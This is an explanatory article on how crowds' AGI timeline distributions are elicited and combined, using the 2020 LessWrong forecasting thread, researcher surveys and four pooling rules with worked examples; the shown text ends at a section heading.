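# Pooling AGI timeline forecasts: collecting and weighting a crowd's distributions, and what differing definitions do to the result

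## AGI timelines as distributions, and the 2020 thread that pooled fourteen of them

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI roughly means AI that can do the whole range of mental work that humans do, though people disagree about exactly what qualifies. Some forecasters name a single year, while others give a distribution that spreads their probability over many years. Several communities have combined their members' distributions into one, hoping the result will be more accurate than most of the individual forecasts. In August 2020, three users of LessWrong, an online forum where AI is a long-standing topic, collected forecasts there and combined fourteen of them into a distribution with a median of June 20, 2047.

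### One forecast, taken apart

In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020), Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2070. He took AGI to mean a system that matches or exceeds humans at 95% or more of economically valuable work. Irpan's three probabilities outline a timeline distribution, which is one person's probabilities that AGI will arrive in each period, after the last date shown, or never.

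Write T for the date on which AGI arrives. The cumulative curve F(t) gives, for each year t, the probability that AGI has arrived by then:

F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

Irpan gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2070, so F(2035) = 0.10, F(2045) = 0.50 and F(2070) = 0.90. F never falls over time, because AGI that has arrived by 2035 has also arrived by 2045. The dates at which F reaches given probabilities are called percentiles, so 2035 is Irpan's 10th percentile, 2045 is his 50th, or median, and 2070 is his 90th. The probability that AGI arrives between two dates is the difference between their values of F. For Irpan, the probability that it arrives between 2035 and 2045 is F(2045) − F(2035), or 40%.

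The density is the slope of F, or the probability per year. Irpan did not say how his probability is distributed between his three dates, so the table spreads it evenly within each interval.

| Period | Probability in the period | Length | Average per year | F at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2035 | 10% | 15 years | 0.7% | 10% |
| 2035 to 2045 | 40% | 10 years | 4% | 50% |
| 2045 to 2070 | 40% | 25 years | 1.6% | 90% |
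| After 2070, or never | 10% | open | – | – |

The most likely date is the one where the density peaks. Here it presumably falls between 2035 and 2045, but three percentiles cannot place it more exactly, because the peak moves depending on how one draws the curve between them. The median is 2045 however one draws the curve. A reader of the LessWrong thread asked for cumulative curves instead of densities for a related reason. The reader pointed out that anyone can get the probability of an interval from a cumulative curve by subtraction, whereas the peak of a density attracts attention and can mislead.

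The last row is the open tail, the probability that a forecaster places beyond the last date on the scale. It usually combines "in 2150" with "never", so F need not reach 1. If a forecaster's open tail exceeds 50%, the median is off the scale and can be reported only as "later than the last date". Any probability of "never", however small, makes the average date infinite, which is a good reason to report medians instead.

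### What a single date leaves out

A forecast can change a lot while its median stays the same, as Irpan's revisions show. Over three and a half years, Irpan (2024) moved his 10% date from 2035 to 2028 but kept his median at 2045 and his 90% date at 2070. His probability of AGI by 2035 rose from 10% to 25%, a large change for anyone planning for the early 2030s. He reasoned that AGI would take a while if progress from scaling up existing models stopped, but not that long if it continued, and he thought the evidence since 2020 favoured continued progress. Such a belief can make early dates more likely without moving the median.

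His earlier revision had also changed the distribution's shape. In 2015 Irpan had put the 10% date at 2045, the median at 2050 and the 90% date at 2070. This placed 40% of the probability between 2045 and 2050, or 8% a year, and only 10% in the three decades before. By 2020 he found this "absurdly skewed". He moved the median five years earlier, to 2045, and the 10% date ten years earlier, to 2035. The 90% date stayed at 2070, so the range between the 10% and 90% dates grew from 25 years to 35. He said he had chosen the particular years by gut feeling.

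### The thread

Some LessWrong readers thought Irpan had not gone far enough. One found it odd to give AGI a 10% chance over the next fifteen years and 40% over the ten after that, since this seemed to require a rather strong view about how the next two decades would go. Another worked on Elicit, a tool the research organisation Ought was developing for drawing probability distributions. This reader had plotted Irpan's old and new forecasts in it and remarked that the narrow window in the 2015 version was much more obvious on the graph. Someone else guessed that many people would revise their timelines once they saw them drawn. Within a few comments, the participants had agreed to open a thread for drawing timelines.

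In *Forecasting Thread* (2020), Amanda Ngo, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ben Pace asked readers for their "timeline until human-level AGI", but did not define human-level AGI. They offered Irpan's two curves as an example. Every answer had to be a forecast, which participants drew in Elicit by assigning probabilities to intervals of dates. The scale ran from January 1, 2021 to January 1, 2100, and an open tail covered later dates and "never". The organisers also invited people to give their reasons and to post the curve of somebody they disagreed with.

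They hypothesized that people who could see and compare one another's timelines would make better predictions. Two participants, Pace and Ethan Perez, revised their forecasts in the comments. The curves also helped people find exactly where they disagreed. One commenter compared Kokotajlo's curve with that of a user called SDM and picked 2030 as the earliest date on which the two differed substantially. The curves gave a 39% chance of AGI before then for Kokotajlo and 5% for SDM, figures that could not have been worked out from their medians alone. The average of the two is 22%, so the commenter proposed a bet at those odds: SDM would pay $78 if AGI came before 2030, and Kokotajlo would pay $22 if it did not.

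Ngo (2020), in *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, reported the combined result. The organisers had weighted the fourteen forecasts by the votes each comment had received and computed a mixture, which is a weighted average of the cumulative curves, year by year. This aggregate had its median at June 20, 2047 and its most likely date at November 2, 2033. The medians of the individual forecasts ran from June 25, 2030 to somewhere after 2100. (The days of the month come from the software, which reads dates off a computed curve.)

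The median and the most likely date of the aggregate are more than thirteen years apart, and either could fairly be reported as the forecast. The reasons people gave suggest where the gap comes from. Ngo sorted these reasons into groups and took the median start date and median end date for each. The window was roughly 2023 to 2033 for people who expected AGI from the methods of 2020, perhaps with improvements, and 2035 to 2060 for those who thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Other reasons pointed to AGI after 2100 or never: people might decide not to build it, a catastrophe might prevent it, or the problem might be harder than it looks. The aggregate's peak falls at the end of the first window and its median in the middle of the second.

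Many participants believed a bit of each, and Perez's forecast shows the effect. He put 25% on AGI arriving between 2024 and 2037 through scaling and combining existing techniques. He spread the other 75% evenly over the rest of the century, with a share of it after 2100. His curve peaked early because the 25% was concentrated in so few years, but a reply under Ngo's post gave its median as 2046.

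A later answer in the thread includes two more probabilities from the mixture, about 30% by 2036 and about one fifth after 2100. They are there for comparison with a forecast by Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes. He forecast transformative AI, which people define by its effect on the economy or society, and gave 10% by 2036, a median of 2060 and one third after 2100. The two extra points give a rough density for the mixture, averaging 2% a year up to 2036, 1.7% from then to the mixture's median and 0.6% from that median to 2100. Although the most likely date under the mixture is in 2033, there is about a 70% chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2036.

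The pooled median of 2047 also depends on the last fifth of the probability, which covers AGI arriving after 2100 or never. If we assume AGI comes before 2100 and drop that fifth, the new median is the date at which the original curve reaches 40%, or about 2042 by linear interpolation between the known points. The pooled median is therefore roughly five years later because some forecasters thought AGI might not come this century, or ever. One participant, for instance, put 52% on "it won't happen" and another 26% on "after 2100".

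The organisers last updated the mixture on September 1, 2020. The page lists twenty answers in all, but the aggregate leaves out those added later, as well as the revisions that participants posted under their old forecasts. A year later, Kokotajlo wrote that his median had moved from late 2034 to 2030. Another participant later moved their median from 2079 to around 2060. The 2047 figure therefore reflects what fourteen people thought in the late summer of 2020, shortly after OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had impressed many of them.

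Ngo warned that the organisers had not specified the question precisely and that people had forecast slightly different things, so she was sharing the results "mostly for curiosity's sake" and making no specific claim about when AGI would arrive. A commenter under her post did not think the numbers were meaningful at all. The caveat is serious. If one person forecast when a machine would pass a test and another forecast when the economy would be transformed, the average of their curves is not a forecast of either event, and it is hard to say what would have to happen by 2047 for the median to have been accurate.

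Some of the other crowds that produce such distributions are much larger than fourteen people. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus let members post and revise forecasts on a question and compute a running aggregate. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned a set of questions on AI progress there, and its later analysis dealt mainly with an aggregate that Metaculus computes by a proprietary method. Other forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* discusses one that asked in what year a milestone would have a 10% or a 90% chance, and also what chance it had by 2026 or 2036. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reworked survey answers that others had published, and its author still had to decide whether to merge the questions about automating tasks with those about automating occupations. Some expert panels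 answer new rounds of questions over time, while others are convened once, as for the XPT, a forecasting tournament held in 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives 2046 as the date of advanced AI for the tournament's experts and 2060 for its superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. *Literature review of TAI timelines* pooled documents instead, averaging published models and forecasts of transformative AI, weighted by how much its team members trusted each. Whoever runs such an exercise has to choose a question, a way of getting a distribution from each source, a weight for each distribution and a rule for combining them. The LessWrong organisers took about the easiest option for each: a phrase they left undefined, a free drawing tool, the forum's own votes and a weighted average.

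## Getting a full distribution from each forecaster

Few people have a complete probability curve in their heads. They may have a year by which AGI seems more likely than not, or two or three scenarios with rough odds. The LessWrong organisers had people draw a curve, while surveys of AI researchers usually ask for three numbers and fit a curve to them. Both methods have to fill in probabilities the forecaster never stated, which can move a median by several years.

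### Drawing a curve in Elicit

In Elicit, a forecaster filled in rows, each with a start date, an end date and the probability that AGI would arrive between them. A row without a start date began at the start of the scale, so someone who gave AGI a 50% chance before 2050 only had to enter "2050" and "50%". Forecasters used separate buttons to set the probability before the start of the scale and the open tail beyond its end. Elicit turned the entries into a smooth density. The forecaster then saved a snapshot and pasted the link into a comment.

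The tool also listed percentiles computed from the curve, so people could check their drawing against their beliefs. One participant's list had a 25% date in March 2033, a median in April 2046 and a 75% date in November 2075. The most likely date was in March 2034, which was 6.9 times as likely as a date in May 2099. Most people can tell whether that last comparison sounds right to them, though hardly anyone would volunteer it.

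Some participants still posted curves they did not mean. One copied the wrong link and shared a flat line. Ben Pace, one of the organisers, gave a 30% chance that humanity would reach a stable state in which nobody could build AGI unilaterally, and would then take as long as it needed. That probability belonged in the open tail, but he accidentally put much of it between 2080 and 2100. A reader said they would have mistaken the error for a forecast of a long AI winter, with the missing breakthrough arriving in the 2080s.

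Tim Dettmers, a deep-learning researcher, thought AGI was physically impossible on classical computers and saw the only real possibility in quantum computers, around 2035 to 2037. If those did not work out, he thought AGI would never come, so he set the probability after 2037 to zero. But the probabilities have to add up to 100%, so a curve with nothing after 2037 and nothing in the open tail means that AGI is certain to arrive by 2037, which is nearly the opposite of his view. A friend advised him to put the "never" cases after 2100, and he corrected the graph.

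The forecasting platform Metaculus also has people draw their distributions, but from ready-made shapes. A forecaster drags a bell-shaped curve along the date axis, adjusts its width, and can add separately weighted curves if one peak is not enough. If a question's range is open at the end, part of the curve can run past the last date. Smooth distributions are easy to enter with these curves, but irregular ones are laborious. Elicit's rows let people enter almost any shape, so they can enter one they did not intend.

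### Building a curve from scenarios

Ethan Perez built his forecast from two scenarios. One was AGI from existing techniques, which he called "prosaic AGI" and split into three stages.

| Stage | Chance that it works | Time needed | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with human-level ability | 3/4 | 1.5 to 4.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Adding vision | 2/3 | 2 to 6 more years | 4 years |
| Adding the ability to act | 1/2 | 0 to 6 more years | 2 years |

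The chance that all three stages work is 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4. This multiplication is valid only if each fraction is the chance that a stage works given that the earlier ones did. Adding up the times for the stages gives a range of 3.5 to 16.5 years, and the medians sum to 8.5 years. Counted from mid-2020, these totals match Perez's window of 2024 to 2037 and his median of 2029.

Perez put 75% on AGI that needs fundamental breakthroughs. He spread 60 of those points evenly over the years to 2100 and put the other 15 after 2100, up from 5 before he received feedback. The 15 points were made up of 5 for the chance that nobody finds the right insights in time, 5 for the chance that the insights come but the computing power does not, and 5 for things he had not thought of, including the fact that some top researchers considered AGI very far off.

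The whole curve is then

F(t) = 0.25 × A(t) + 0.60 × B(t)

where A(t) is the cumulative curve for prosaic AGI and B(t) rises in a straight line from 0 at the start of 2021 to 1 at the start of 2100. F stops at 85% in 2100 because the remaining 15% is in the open tail. After 2037, A(t) is 1 and F grows by 0.60/79, or about 0.76 percentage points a year. It reaches 50% around the end of 2053.

However, the curve Perez had drawn had its median in 2046. The probable cause appears in the comments under *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, where a member of the Elicit team computed the distribution directly from his description. Perez saw that the computed tail was flat, as he had intended, while his own had "an unintentional decay" from Elicit's smoothing. A decay shifts probability from the late decades to the early ones, which makes the median earlier, and it may well account for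 most of the gap of nearly eight years. Perez then found the correct version slightly odd, since it did not fall towards zero and ended arbitrarily at 2100. Adam Gleave, whose feedback had prompted the earlier revision, had suggested a deliberate decay, arguing that researchers find the easier breakthroughs first.

Other participants made this translation less carefully. One gave three scenarios with probabilities of 5%, 10% and 50%, so 35% of the curve had no scenario behind it. The same person guessed that five more hours of thought might move the 50% to anything between 20% and 80%. A single curve can't show that uncertainty, and a curve sketched in ten minutes counts the same in the pool as one that took days.

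### A curve from one rule

The user datscilly started from a rule of thumb rather than a view of the technology, and gave it the most weight. The rule is that something has a 50% chance of lasting at least twice as long as it already has. AI research had lasted 64 years by 2020, counting from the Dartmouth summer conference of 1956, so the rule gives a 50% chance that AGI takes at least another 64 years.

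The rule as stated fixes only the median. To get the other percentiles, suppose that the present is equally likely to be any point in the stretch between 1956 and AGI. Write a for the years that have passed and R for the years still to go. The wait is longer than r years when the share of the stretch already behind us is smaller than a/(a + r). Since every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely, this has probability a/(a + r), and therefore

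P(R ≤ r) = r/(a + r)

Setting this equal to a probability p and solving for r gives r = a × p/(1 − p). With a = 64:

| Probability p | p/(1 − p) | Years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1/3 | 21.3 | 2041 |
| 50% | 1 | 64 | 2084 |
| 75% | 3 | 192 | 2212 |

These are datscilly's figures, conditional on AGI arriving eventually. The rule has a very long tail, with 44% of the probability on dates after 2100 and 11% on waits of more than 500 years, close to datscilly's own 10% for a wait that long. The forecast datscilly posted was earlier than the rule alone would give, because it also included a scenario where current methods scale to AGI, with a 50% chance of arrival between 2028 and 2045.

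One objection was that the rule's probability density is highest at the start, with about 1.5% in the first year and less in each year after it, even though in 2020 there was plenty of evidence against AGI in the next few months. Nuño Sempere, another participant, started from datscilly's curve and moved some of the probability from the first five years to later ones.

Whether to count calendar years or researcher-years matters more. A commenter proposed researcher-years, since most AI researchers had worked only in the previous decade or so. If total researcher-years double every ten years, the rule gives a median wait of 10 years instead of 64. The same commenter doubted that any reference class makes sense here, because the argument would put the field halfway to a rat's brain, a human emulation and a vastly superhuman AI all at once. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on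 the reference class, which the rule doesn't specify.

### Three numbers and a fitted curve

Survey organizers cannot expect hundreds of busy researchers to draw a probability curve. Some early polls did not collect probabilities. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth meeting, 123 people picked the period in which they expected machines to first simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% of them chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never", but these shares do not show how confident each person was.

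In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*) asked 170 experts for three points on a cumulative curve: the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. For each probability, respondents chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked "never". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean answer for 50% was 2081, 41 years later than the median, because a few answers many centuries away raise the mean but barely move the median.

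The averages exclude the "never" answers. Only 2 people answered "never" to the 10% question and 7 to the 50% question, but 28 of the 170 (16.5%) did so for the 90% question. If these 28 count as later than any date, the median of all 170 answers is about 60% of the way up the 142 dated answers rather than halfway, so the 90% date is later than 2075.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, faced the same problem but offered no "never" box. They let respondents type any number of years and counted anything above 5,000 as "never". Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave at least one such answer, and some confirmed in the comments that they meant "never". Another 7 left blanks or gave dates in the wrong order. None of these answers could go into the fitted curves.

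The fitting itself works as follows. The analyst chooses a family of curves, usually the gamma distribution, which starts at zero on the day of the survey and has two parameters, a shape k and a scale θ. A computer then looks for the values that bring the curve closest to the respondent's three points, by minimising

(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²

where each p is a stated probability and each t the number of years that goes with it. Two parameters cannot in general match three points exactly, so the fitted curve usually misses all of them by a little.

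Irpan's 2020 forecast shows how much curve fitting can change a forecaster's answers. His 10%, 50% and 90% dates were 15, 25 and 50 years away. The best-fitting gamma curve gives roughly 14%, 47% and 95% at those dates. The median hardly moves, but the 90% date comes forward from 2070 to about 2064, and the curve leaves only around 0.1% for after 2100. Irpan had left 10% for everything after 2070, including "never". A gamma curve can't represent "never" because it must eventually reach 100%, a limitation that Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) acknowledge for their own survey in *Forecasting AI Progress*. AI Impacts, the research project behind the longest-running survey of AI researchers, calls its individual curves "attempted reconstructions" of people's probabilities in its *2022 ai expert survey results*.

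### What the wording does

A survey can collect three points on a forecaster's distribution in two natural ways. With the fixed-probabilities wording, respondents give the years by which they think AGI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. With the fixed-years wording, they give the probability that AGI will arrive within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a definite curve in mind would describe the same curve either way.

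AI Impacts tested this in 2016 by assigning half its respondents to each wording. The question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For both wordings, its analysts fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves by taking the mean probability in each year. People asked for years gave earlier dates than people asked for probabilities.

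Zhang and colleagues found the same in late 2019 among researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They compared the dates at which each person's fitted curve reached 50%. The fixed-probabilities wording made timelines 57% shorter, and it was the only significant predictor in the model that included both demographic details and survey features. For example, a median 40 years away under the fixed-years wording would be about 17 years away under the fixed-probabilities wording.

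Part of the gap may come from the curve fitting. People given the fixed-probabilities wording state their median, but for those given the fixed-years wording, the analyst has to infer it. If a respondent gives less than 50% at the last year offered, the inferred median falls after every year they were asked about. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noted that the 2016 results did not reveal which wording was more accurate. The published aggregate combines the two, so its date depends partly on how many people got each wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

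Comparisons between rounds are safer if the mix of wordings stays the same. AI Impacts ran its fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the survey team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and analyzed 1,580 of them. The 50% date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Portfolio says respondents were asked for the year in which the probability reaches 50%. In the earlier rounds, at least, many respondents never answered that question, and the 50% date was a point on an average of fitted curves. The largest change between two rounds, twelve years, is about half the size of the wording effect in the example above.

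### Whether the forecasts are independent

Averaging many forecasts helps because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel. Suppose that the errors of n forecasters are equally large on average and that any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Fourteen people with uncorrelated errors count as fourteen. With a correlation of 0.2 they count as about four, and with 0.5 as fewer than two.

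Participants in the LessWrong thread could see all the earlier curves, the arguments for them and a running aggregate. One wrote that the outside view and other commenters had mostly influenced their estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo said his reasoning was basically similar to Perez's. Sempere built on datscilly's curve and noticed afterwards that his result resembled the aggregate at the time. He also criticised other participants for not updating on one another's predictions.

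His advice is sensible for an individual, because a person's all-things-considered view, which gives weight to what others think, is often a better forecast than their own impression, which rests on their analysis alone. But a pool of all-things-considered views counts some opinions more than once. If Alice posts her own impression and Bob posts an even mix of hers and his, the average of the two curves is 75% Alice's impression. Sempere asked Kokotajlo which kind he had posted, and Kokotajlo answered that it was his all-things-considered forecast, though he had not changed it much in light of other people's opinions. Most participants did not specify which kind they had posted.

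Perez had the same problem with his own curve. He wanted to average other people's distributions into his, so the member of the Elicit team made a version that kept his 25% for prosaic AGI and his 15% for after 2100 but replaced the flat 60% with datscilly's curve up to 2100. Its median was 2040. Perez thought this version represented his beliefs better, but he suspected some double counting, since datscilly's rule arguably already covers AGI by the prosaic route. A pool containing both this curve and datscilly's would also count datscilly's forecast twice. Perez suggested that each person show two distributions, one made before seeing anyone else's and one made after. An organiser could then pool the first set and use the second to see how far people had moved.

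*How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) gives some reason to worry about letting forecasters see each other's estimates. In its experiment, 144 people answered simpler, factual questions, estimating each answer five times. Between rounds, some saw the average of the others' estimates, some saw all of them, and a control group saw neither. The estimates of the informed groups converged, but their average did not become more accurate. The true value more often ended up near the edge of the range of estimates, or outside it, and people grew more confident without becoming more accurate. However, the participants exchanged only numbers, while people in the LessWrong thread also gave reasons, and a good argument can lead people to correct an error that averaging would leave in place.

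Metaculus hides the community's forecast for a while after a question opens, which keeps it from influencing the first forecasts but not later revisions. Survey respondents do not normally see one another's answers, but their errors may still be correlated. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that attendees of a conference on human-level AI gave shorter timelines, with less uncertainty, than attendees of two general AI conferences, although everyone filled in the questionnaire separately.

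## Combining the distributions into one

An organiser who has a cumulative curve from every forecaster must then combine them into one. The obvious method is to average the probabilities that people give for a chosen date. Another is to average the dates at which their curves reach a chosen probability, say 25%. With the same forecasts and weights, the two methods can give answers more than ten years apart.

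This example combines the forecasts of three invented forecasters, each with a weight of one third. A expects AGI soon, B expects it around the middle of the century, and C doubts that it will come before 2100. All three curves start at zero in 2020 and run in straight lines between the dates in the table. None of the forecasters gives dates beyond 2100.

| Probability of AGI by | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2075 | 2100 |
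|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 65% | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| B | 10% | 30% | 50% | 75% | 85% |
| C | 2% | 6% | 12% | 25% | 40% |

### Four combining rules

The linear pool averages the probabilities at each date:

F(t) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(t)

Here Fᵢ is forecaster i's curve, wᵢ is their weight, and the weights add up to 1. For 2050, the formula gives (75 + 50 + 12)/3 = 45.7%. It also handles open tails. A, B and C assign 15%, 15% and 60% to "after 2100 or never", so the pooled probability is 30%.

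The rule also treats intervals consistently. The three forecasters give AGI a 25%, 20% and 4% chance of arriving in the 2030s. The average is 16.3%, which is also the difference between the pooled probabilities for 2040 and 2030. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) points out that a linear formula has the same form for cumulative curves, densities and the probabilities of events, unlike a nonlinear one.

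The linear pool is exactly right when one of the forecasters has the correct curve, nobody knows which, and wᵢ is the probability that it is forecaster i. The weighted average then follows from the laws of probability. Ngo suggested in *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* that people build their own forecasts this way, weighting each scenario's distribution by the scenario's probability. A group of forecasters rarely meets those conditions, because each usually knows something that the others don't.

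Quantile averaging works on the dates:

F⁻¹(p) = Σ wᵢFᵢ⁻¹(p)

where F⁻¹(p) is the date at which a curve reaches probability p. A reaches 25% in early 2026, B in mid-2037 and C in 2075, so the quantile average reaches 25% in 2046. The idea is over a century old. Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, trace it to a biologist named Vincent, which is why some of the literature calls it "Vincentization".

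Averaging dates fails at higher probabilities. C's curve doesn't reach 50% by 2100, so the three medians can't be averaged. The combined curve stops at 40%, in 2058, because C's curve goes no higher. An organiser could make up a median for C, but 2150 would give a combined median of 2078, while 2300 would give 2128. If C puts more than 50% on "never", no date would be correct. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) notes a similar problem with curves that have a flat stretch. If someone thinks AGI will come either in the 2030s or after 2060, their cumulative probability stays the same in the years between, so there is no single date to average.

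The median curve takes the middle probability at each date:

F(t) = median of F₁(t), …, Fₙ(t)

B's curve never rises above A's or falls below C's, so the median curve is B's, with a median of 2050. Unlike quantile averaging, this rule works even when some forecasters never reach 50%, because all that matters is that they are later than the middle forecaster. With an odd number of forecasters, taking the median of the probabilities also gives the same result as taking the median of the dates. However, the rule ignores how far the other forecasts are from the middle one. A could raise the probability for 2030 from 40% to 90% without changing the result.

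The geometric mean of odds converts each probability into odds, multiplies them together and takes a root:

F(t)/(1 − F(t)) = Π [Fᵢ(t)/(1 − Fᵢ(t))]^wᵢ

For 2050, the odds are 3 for A, 1 for B and 0.136 for C. Their product is 0.409, and its cube root is 0.742, which corresponds to a probability of 42.6%. Taking the cube root of the product is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back, so this method belongs to a family that Gneiting and Ranjan describe, in which the analyst transforms every probability with some function h, averages the results and transforms back. With h(x) = x, this gives the linear pool.

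The main advantage of pooling odds by their geometric mean is that the result is the same whether the forecasters update on new evidence before pooling or the organiser updates the pool afterwards. Suppose people learn something that is twice as likely if AGI comes by 2050 as if it doesn't. Everyone should double their odds, which doubles the geometric mean, so the pooled probability is 59.8% either way. The linear pool gives 57.9% if the forecasters update first and 62.7% if the organiser updates the pool.

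The geometric mean of odds handles very small probabilities badly. If C cut the probability for 2050 from 12% to 0.1%, the linear pool would fall by four percentage points, to 41.7%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall by thirty, to 12.6%. If C gave exactly zero, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever A and B thought. Such zeros occur in hand-drawn timelines. For instance, a curve that expressed Tim Dettmers's view literally would hold the aggregate at zero until 2035. The method also gives inconsistent results for intervals. Applying it directly to the three probabilities for the 2030s gives 13.2%, but the combined curve rises by 16.7 points over that decade.

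The results for all four rules are below, with decimals so readers can check them. A dash means the rule produces no result.

| Rule | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2075 | By 2100 | Reaches 25% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 17.3% | 33.7% | 45.7% | 60.7% | 70.0% | 2034.7 | 2057.2 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 10.3% | 27.0% | 42.6% | 62.4% | 73.5% | 2038.9 | 2059.1 |
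| Median curve | 10.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 85.0% | 2037.5 | 2050.0 |
| Quantile averaging | 6.9% | 18.0% | 29.7% | – | – | 2046.3 | – |

The medians that exist lie within a decade of each other. The probabilities for the early years differ much more in proportion. The chance of AGI by 2030 is 17% under the linear pool and 7% under quantile averaging. For someone deciding what to do before 2030, that difference matters more than whether the median is 2057 or 2059.

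### Why the linear pool is wide and can have several peaks

Disagreement between forecasters makes the linear pool wider than its members. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, give the formula for the variance, the usual measure of spread:

σ² = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

Here μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance of each member, and μ is the mean of the pool. The first term is the members' average variance. The second measures how far apart their means are, and is positive unless all the means are equal. The formula applies only to the dated part of a forecast, since "never" has no date, but the same mechanism applies to the whole curve.

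Taylor and Meng illustrate the difference between quantile averaging and linear pooling with two bell curves centred at −0.15 and 0.15, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Quantile averaging gives a single bell curve centred at 0 with the same standard deviation. The linear pool has a standard deviation of 0.18 and a peak on either side of 0. An equal mixture of two bell curves of the same width has two peaks once their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. The dip between the peaks makes sense if one of the two forecasters is right and nobody knows which, but if both are partly right, the answer probably lies in the middle.

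The height of the peaks depends on how concentrated each forecast is. The density of the linear pool is the weighted average of the members' densities, so in the example it is 1.7% a year in the 2020s, 1.6% in the 2030s, 1.2% in the 2040s and 0.6% a year from 2050 to 2075. The most likely decade is the 2020s, even though only A ranks it first, because A supplies more than three quarters of the density in that decade. The median, in 2057, depends on how much probability falls on either side of it, not on how concentrated that probability is.

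The same mechanism explains why the median in the LessWrong thread falls nearly fourteen years after the most likely date. The window for AGI from existing methods was about ten years long, and the one for AGI after a breakthrough about twenty-five. Ten percentage points of pooled probability add 1 point a year to the density when spread over the shorter window, but only 0.4 over the longer one. The early scenario could therefore produce the peak while holding a minority of the probability. The later forecasts pulled the median towards the middle of the century without forming a comparable peak.

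The pooled curve does not show whether its early peak came from a few people who were confident of early AGI or from many who gave it a modest chance. Perez's forecast by itself had an early peak and a much later median. The organisers could not have used quantile averaging instead of the mixture to get a smoother result. At least one forecaster's median lay after 2100, so they could not have averaged the medians.

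### Calibrated forecasters, under-confident pool

There is a mathematical argument that a wide pool is too wide if its members are calibrated, even though the width might look like sensible caution. Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Among calibrated forecasts, a narrower, or sharper, distribution is more useful, so the aim is to be as sharp as possible without losing calibration.

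Statisticians test whole distributions by looking up each cumulative curve's value, Zᵢ, at the date the event happened. If AGI arrived in 2040, Zᵢ would be 0.65 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.06 for C. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives them a variance of 1/12. If the distributions are too narrow, outcomes land in the tails too often, so the values cluster near 0 and 1 and their variance is above 1/12. If the distributions are too wide, the values cluster in the middle and their variance is below 1/12.

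Gneiting and Ranjan use this to prove that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is under-confident. The argument is short. Because the pool's curve is the average of the members' curves, its value at the outcome is the average of theirs:

Z = Σ wᵢZᵢ

The average of several variables with equal variance has a smaller variance than each of them, unless they are perfectly correlated. So if every Zᵢ has a variance of 1/12 and the forecasters sometimes disagree, Z has a variance below 1/12. For three equally weighted forecasters whose Zᵢ have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance of Z is 1/12 × (1 + 2 × 0.5)/3, or 1/18. No choice of positive weights can raise it to 1/12, because the theorem holds for all of them.

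Averaging ignores the fact that people have different evidence. Suppose two forecasters start from a 50% chance of some event, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 80%, or odds of 4. Someone with both pieces would multiply the odds to get 16, a probability of 94%. The linear pool and the geometric mean of odds both give 80%, so switching to the geometric mean doesn't solve the problem by itself. Gneiting and Ranjan allow weights that add up to more than 1 for transformations like the logarithm of the odds. Weights this large push the result away from 50%. A weight of 1 for each forecaster would give the correct 94% here, but the result would be much too high if both had relied on the same article.

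Another remedy keeps the linear pool but passes its probabilities through a curve that narrows or widens the distribution. Gneiting and Ranjan use the cumulative curve of a beta distribution, whose two parameters the analyst estimates from past forecasts and outcomes. They test this on share prices and on daily temperatures at Seattle-Tacoma Airport, where past forecasts and outcomes are plentiful. Wu and Griffin let the correction change as new outcomes arrive. AGI will provide at most one outcome and has provided none so far, so there is nothing to fit a correction to. An organiser would have to borrow the correction from other questions and hope that people err in the same way about AGI.

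### What disagreement does for accuracy

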